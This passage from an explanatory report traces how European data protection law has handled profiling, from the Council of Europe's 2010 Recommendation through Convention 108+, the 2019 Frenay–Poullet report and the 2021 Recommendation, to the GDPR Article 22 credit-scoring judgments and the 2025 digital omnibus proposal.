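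Under Principle 5.3, people can object to the use of their data for profiling even if no decision has followed. They need no reason if the purpose is direct marketing, but otherwise they must have compelling grounds relating to their own situation. The memorandum gives the example of an applicant refused a loan because of where they live, their unstable employment and their lack of a telephone contract. The applicant could explain that several employers had gone bankrupt one after another, and that a new job had forced a hurried move. If the objection is justified, the bank should stop using the applicant's data for profiling, but it does not have to grant the loan or have an employee reconsider the application.

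Principle 5.5 lets people object to decisions based solely on profiling, but keeps the threshold of legal or significant effects that the authors had wanted to remove. It also makes an exception for contracts and for steps taken at a person's request before a contract, provided safeguards are in place. Loan applications, the study's central example, can therefore fall outside this principle. The memorandum suggests that job applicants could contest a profile in an interview, which is the nearest thing to a non-automated channel.

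Principle 3.11 prohibits the use of sensitive data for profiling unless the data are necessary for a lawful and specific purpose and national law provides safeguards. The drafters knew about the danger described in the study, since they explain how a company could mine anonymous people's purchases for signs of homosexuality and then apply the result to a known customer. Because Principle 3.11 applies to personal data, it arguably restricts the guess about the customer but does not forbid the search for the pattern.

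In other respects the Recommendation goes beyond the study. Principle 3.5 would generally forbid profiling people who cannot consent for themselves, including children. Under Principle 3.7, online services should offer information about themselves without profiling visitors by default. Principle 8.5 calls for measures to stop anyone from re-identifying people from anonymous statistical results. The study had described this danger but had not proposed a specific rule for profiling.

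Principles 3.9 and 3.10 require controllers to limit errors and periodically re-evaluate both their data and their statistical inferences. These requirements are a practical response to the study's criticism of wrongful refusals. However, a lender might have to accept some applicants with low scores to estimate how many good payers it turns away, and the Recommendation does not require this.

The memorandum's guidance on relevance could also have restricted data mining considerably. The drafters write that it would be unfair for a company selling an ordinary consumer product to ask whether people own a goldfish or read Asterix, even if the answers turned out to predict sales. They say data should have some apparent link to the expected result from the outset. Yet elsewhere they use chocolate consumption as a predictor of interest in distant travel and object only if the correlation is out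 of date, even though this link seems no more apparent than the ones they reject.

### Profiling by the state

EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, criticised the draft of June 2010. In EDRi's *Council of Europe draft Recommendation on Profiling* (2010), Joe McNamee wrote that earlier drafts had addressed the private sector and let states choose whether to extend the rules to public bodies. The June draft seemed to take profiling by the state for granted and let governments avoid most of the rules on lawfulness, information and individual rights. McNamee thought it could therefore increase the risks it described.

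The memorandum gives several reasons for the decision to cover public bodies, though it does not mention EDRi. Private companies increasingly do public work, such as transporting prisoners, so the two sectors would be difficult to separate. Rules for companies alone would distort competition and leave people unprotected when authorities use profiling to award benefits. Convention 108 does not distinguish between the two sectors.

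These are good reasons for covering the state. But the drafters also write that they "immediately" ruled out a text limited to the private sector, which is hard to reconcile with EDRi's account of the earlier drafts. Hunton Privacy Blog also described the October 2009 version as dealing with the private sector.

EDRi's complaint about exemptions still stands, even though the Recommendation covers public bodies. Section 6 of the adopted text allows states to set aside the rules on lawfulness, information and individual rights for reasons including security, crime prevention and the state's monetary interests, which cover measures against tax and benefit fraud. According to the memorandum, any exemption must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society, a test on which the European Court of Human Rights has extensive case law. This test is a real limit, but people may struggle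 to invoke it if nobody has to tell them about the profiling. The general principles on privacy and non-discrimination in Section 2 still apply, although the drafters say they do not create legal obligations.

EDRi had also asked what "informed consent" would mean in practice. Under the adopted text, controllers must prove that people gave informed consent, and consent must be explicit for sensitive data. For other data, the memorandum sometimes allows a website to infer consent merely because it links to a page explaining its profiling, so a visitor who never opened that page could count as having agreed.

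## What became of the study's ideas after 2010?

Later European texts gave people most of the rights that the 2008 study proposed, though usually with conditions that Poullet and his co-authors had hoped to avoid. Legislators were slower to accept that the law should cover profiling from the moment the first observation is stored.

### The 2010 report on gaps in the treaty

While the profiling recommendation was still a draft, researchers at Poullet's centre in Namur wrote a wider review of Convention 108 for the bureau of the Consultative Committee. *Report on the lacunae of the Convention for the protection of individuals* (Dinant, de Terwangne and Moiny, 2010) examined how well the treaty worked for geolocation, cookies and social networks. Dinant wrote the technical part. The law professor Cécile de Terwangne and the researcher Jean-Philippe Moiny wrote the legal part, with Poullet as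 one of two collaborators.

They described profiling as two steps, finding characteristics linked to a behaviour and then treating people according to them, which is closer to Bygrave's division than to the 2008 study's three stages. They left the regulation of profiling to the draft recommendation, but they wanted Convention 108 to include two rights that matter a great deal to people who are profiled. One would protect people from significant decisions based solely on an automated assessment of their personality. The other would let them learn the logic behind any automated processing of their data. They modelled both rights on the EU's 1995 directive.

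The report also discusses a suggestion by the Canadian law professor Pierre Trudel that organisations should disclose the data behind each decision without being asked. A loan applicant could then notice that a missed payment on her record was somebody else's, without having to understand the scoring software. Trudel's idea would not help an applicant whose data were correct but who behaved differently from others in her category.

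Some arguments from 2008 return. Dinant again maintains that the European Convention on Human Rights protects people's private lives even if nobody can identify them. The legal authors warn that statistics and research need precautions even when the data are anonymous, because someone could later apply the resulting profiles to individuals. They also suggest how unidentified people could use their rights. A company that knows a visitor only by a cookie number should accept that number, instead of proof of identity, when the visitor asks to see the data.

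### Convention 108+

The Committee of Ministers adopted the modernised treaty at Elsinore in May 2018, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention 108 Plus* (2018). Article 9 gives everyone a right not to be significantly affected by a decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It also lets people learn the reasoning behind data processing when a controller applies the results to them.

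The right to know the reasoning comes close to the protocol suggested in 2008, because it does not require a significant decision. Even a shopper who had only received a brochure could use it. The right concerning automated decisions is more limited. It keeps the words "significantly" and "solely", which the 2008 study had raised concerns about, and it obliges a bank to consider an applicant's views without expressly requiring a person to reconsider the loan. However, its only specific exception is for decisions authorised by a law that contains safeguards. Unlike the 2010 Recommendation, it has no specific exception for contracts.

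Convention 108+ was still not in force in May 2026. It needs 38 ratifications and had 34 on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

### What machine learning had changed by 2019

Poullet returned to the subject with Benoît Frenay, a computer scientist at Namur, in *Profiling and Convention 108+*, a report for the Consultative Committee dated 18 November 2019. Frenay and Poullet (2019) reviewed developments since the 2010 Recommendation and argued for a new one. Frenay wrote the technical section under Poullet's supervision. Poullet wrote the legal section with Frenay's help, so his own views are easier to identify here than in the 2008 study.

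Frenay explains machine learning through an estate agency that wants to predict property prices. The agency might start with a formula like this:

price = a × floor area + b × bedrooms + c × nearby shops + d × pollution + e × age

At first nobody knows the values of a, b, c, d and e. During training, a computer looks for the values that bring the formula's estimates closest to the prices of properties the agency has already sold. During prediction, the agency enters the details of a new property and gets an estimate. Profilers more often predict a category, such as customers who are likely to leave for a competitor, but they go through the same two phases. Training corresponds roughly to what the 2008 study called data mining, and prediction to inference.

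If a bank used a formula of this kind, an employee could see how much a customer's eight months abroad had lowered her score. Nobody can do that with Google's image recognition network Inception-v3, which has 23,885,392 parameters. Its calculations are known exactly but are too complex for a person to interpret. Frenay considers this less of a problem for music recommendations than for refusals of credit. He finds medicine a harder case, since an opaque model may be more accurate than one a doctor can explain.

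Poullet exaggerates how much machine learning differs from earlier profiling. He contrasts machine learning with older "expert systems", which applied rules written by human specialists, and stresses that it relies on correlation rather than causal explanation. But the 2008 study had already described profiling as correlation without explanation, and had listed neural networks among its tools. The larger changes were in the amount of data, the complexity of the models and the number of organisations involved.

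Poullet also prefers the word "model" to "profile" for these systems, because some of them go straight from data to an action, such as sending an advertisement, without first creating a profile. This is hard to reconcile with Frenay's section, in which even a deep neural network is trained before it makes predictions. A model that keeps learning still has a specific set of parameters when it scores someone. Poullet does see a use for the word "profile", because an explicit profile makes it easier to notice discrimination against everyone who fits it.

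Frenay's account improves on the 2008 discussion of purpose. In supervised learning, developers have examples with known answers, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay, so they know from the outset what they want to predict. In unsupervised learning, the software divides customers into groups that nobody defined beforehand, and the company may decide only afterwards what to do with them. A duty to specify a purpose in advance conflicts mainly with unsupervised learning.

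Both kinds can conflict with the duty to use no more data than necessary. Poullet imagines a tax authority whose data mining finds that potential fraudsters run companies with 200 to 400 employees, drive red cars of a certain age, take all-inclusive Mediterranean holidays, and have a child and a dog. The authority could hardly have known beforehand that it would need to know the colour of a person's car. Poullet doesn't resolve the problem, but he proposes that each industry discuss with those affected how much data its members may use. Data protection authorities or legislators could then step in if necessary.

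### Many actors, and harm to groups

The bank in the 2008 study did most of its profiling itself, even if it bought some of the data elsewhere. By 2019 a company could download free software, rent computing power and adapt a model that someone else had trained. Frenay gives the example of Stanford researchers who wanted to classify skin lesions. They took Inception-v3, a model already trained on 1.2 million images from the public ImageNet collection, and retrained it on 129,450 photographs of skin. Bias could have come from either set of images, and a clinic that later used such a system might not have chosen either set.

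Convention 108+ and the EU's rules place most duties on the controller. Poullet wants commercial suppliers of data and algorithms to describe the limitations of their products and help with risk assessment and testing. He asks whether some should count as joint controllers, and cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the operator of a Facebook fan page shared responsibility with Facebook. (He describes the operator as a singer's fan club that paid for data about its readers. It was in fact a training company, and Facebook provided the statistics free of charge.)

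Frenay and Poullet would spare open-source developers heavy obligations, because these developers give their work away, cannot control who uses it, and could well stop publishing it if their duties were too onerous. But the exemption leaves open part of the gap that the 2008 study found at the start of the process. A flawed public dataset can end up in many products, and Frenay and Poullet rely on scientific criticism and each user's own checks to catch the flaws.

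Poullet also pays much more attention to groups than the 2008 study did. If a system associates a district with illiteracy, an employer could mark down every applicant who lives there, and no one could see this pattern from a single applicant's file. Personalised insurance creates a different problem, because the more closely premiums follow each customer's predicted risk, the less customers share risk with one another.

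He therefore wants risk assessments to consider social justice, cultural diversity and democracy as well as privacy, and associations to be able to complain on a group's behalf. Data protection authorities should investigate these complaints even if they cannot yet punish the harm. They could publicly condemn a practice, though an insurer that profits from it might ignore them.

### Poullet's recommendations

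Poullet's main recommendation is to regulate profiling according to its risks. He thinks a single set of rules for all profiling would be dangerous and in many cases excessive. Before a contract, he would apply extra safeguards to five kinds of profiling:

- profiling young people;
- setting individual prices;
- revealing sensitive characteristics;
- selecting customers;
- recruiting staff.

He also regards the evaluation of existing customers and employees as high-risk, since it can decide who gets a loan or a promotion.

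A lender would have to test its system for bias and take account of consumers' interests when assessing the risks. Applicants could find out which data the lender had used, where the data came from and roughly how much weight each criterion carried. The lender would also need a unit with enough expertise to question the computer's result, a more concrete version of the "non-automated channel" that the 2008 study left undefined. Approximate weights would be easy to provide for a simple formula but might mean little for a neural network. Poullet accepts that a full explanation may be impossible and asks the company to give whatever information it has. He would allow trade secrecy only as a partial defence.

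Public authorities would face stricter rules. An independent body of experts from several fields would assess their systems before and during use, while most private companies could choose whether to submit theirs. Citizens could run a simulation to see how an algorithm would treat them. If profiling led an authority to suspect someone of benefit fraud, the file would have to record this, presumably so that officials did not mistake the suspicion for ordinary evidence.

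As in 2008, Poullet treats profiling as a single process. He writes that "there can be no question of separating the various stages of profiling", and that the final stage should determine how to judge the earlier ones. He also wants people to be told about the anonymous data behind their profiles. A driver would not understand her premium if her insurer told her it had used her address but not that it had also used local theft figures.

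By 2019 Poullet had become more flexible about what to prohibit. The 2008 study had proposed banning any search for links between consumer profiles and sensitive traits. He was now willing to allow profiling that revealed such traits if the person explicitly consented and could have chosen a service without profiling, and if the information was directly relevant to the service. His example was a music platform that uses a listener's African background when recommending songs. But he was sceptical of consent in general because individuals have little bargaining power, and he preferred that consumer groups negotiate the terms of large-scale profiling.

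### The 2021 Recommendation

The Committee of Ministers adopted a new recommendation on profiling, CM/Rec(2021)8, in November 2021. According to the Council of Europe's announcement, the new text updates the 2010 Recommendation in response to radical changes in profiling techniques and aligns it with Convention 108+.

Several of Poullet's themes reappear. The definition of profiling now mentions machine learning, and the values that states should protect include social justice, cultural diversity and democracy. But the announcement does not credit the 2019 report, and Poullet had taken these broader concerns from the Consultative Committee's guidelines on big data and artificial intelligence, which the drafters could have used directly.

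The 2010 definition required someone to apply a profile of a category of people to an individual. The 2021 definition covers any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or economic situation. It is nearly the same as the definition in Article 4(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Frenay and Poullet had written that the GDPR definition did not deviate from the 2010 one, but some of the earlier examples count as profiling under only one of the two.

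| Example | 2010 definition | 2021 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A bank scores a traveller using patterns in other customers' repayments | Covered | Covered |
| A television operator analyses one viewer's log to work out her interests | Not covered | Covered |
| The operator stores the log without analysing it | Not covered | Not covered |
| A bank lists customers whose income exceeds a fixed amount | Not covered, according to the memorandum | Unclear |
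| An analyst looks for patterns in wholly anonymous records | Not covered | Not covered |

The new definition therefore includes what the 2008 study called specific profiling, but only once someone uses the record to evaluate the person. It also refers only to the use of "data" to evaluate someone, whereas the GDPR refers to "personal data". Anonymous theft figures can therefore form part of the profiling if an insurer combines them with a driver's personal data. This fits Poullet's view that anonymous data matter, although the announcement gives no reason for the wording.

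### Credit scores under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and its Article 22 replaced Article 15 of the 1995 directive. Poullet believes that the 2010 Recommendation inspired the GDPR's rules on high-risk processing. He cites no drafting document, and EU legislators could have developed the idea from their own directive, which already required prior checks on processing that presented "specific risks".

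Article 22 still concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may take them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A refused loan applicant thus has a right to reach a human, as the 2008 study called for, but someone who receives a brochure usually does not.

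The Court of Justice dealt with the word "solely" in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided explaining the score because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know the method.

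The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. That settles one doubt about the old directive, which had left the question to each state. The doubt about "solely" is only partly resolved. An agency can no longer escape the rule just because another company sends the refusal, but it is still unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply when an employee also examines the file.

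In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court considered what people can learn about such a score. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A bank could tell its traveller, for instance, that she would have received the loan if she had spent two months abroad instead of eight.

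This kind of explanation is possible even with a neural network, because the company can change one entry and run the model again. It would not show the traveller why time abroad predicts missed payments, or whether the bank should use it. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

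Neither judgment settles when an advertisement or a price set for an individual affects someone "significantly". They also do not extend the GDPR to the mining of anonymous records, so the 2008 study's concern about the early stages of profiling remains.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new wording would describe when companies may take automated decisions, instead of beginning with a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Lenders would find it easier to justify fully automated refusals, and applicants would depend more on their right to have a person review the decision afterwards.
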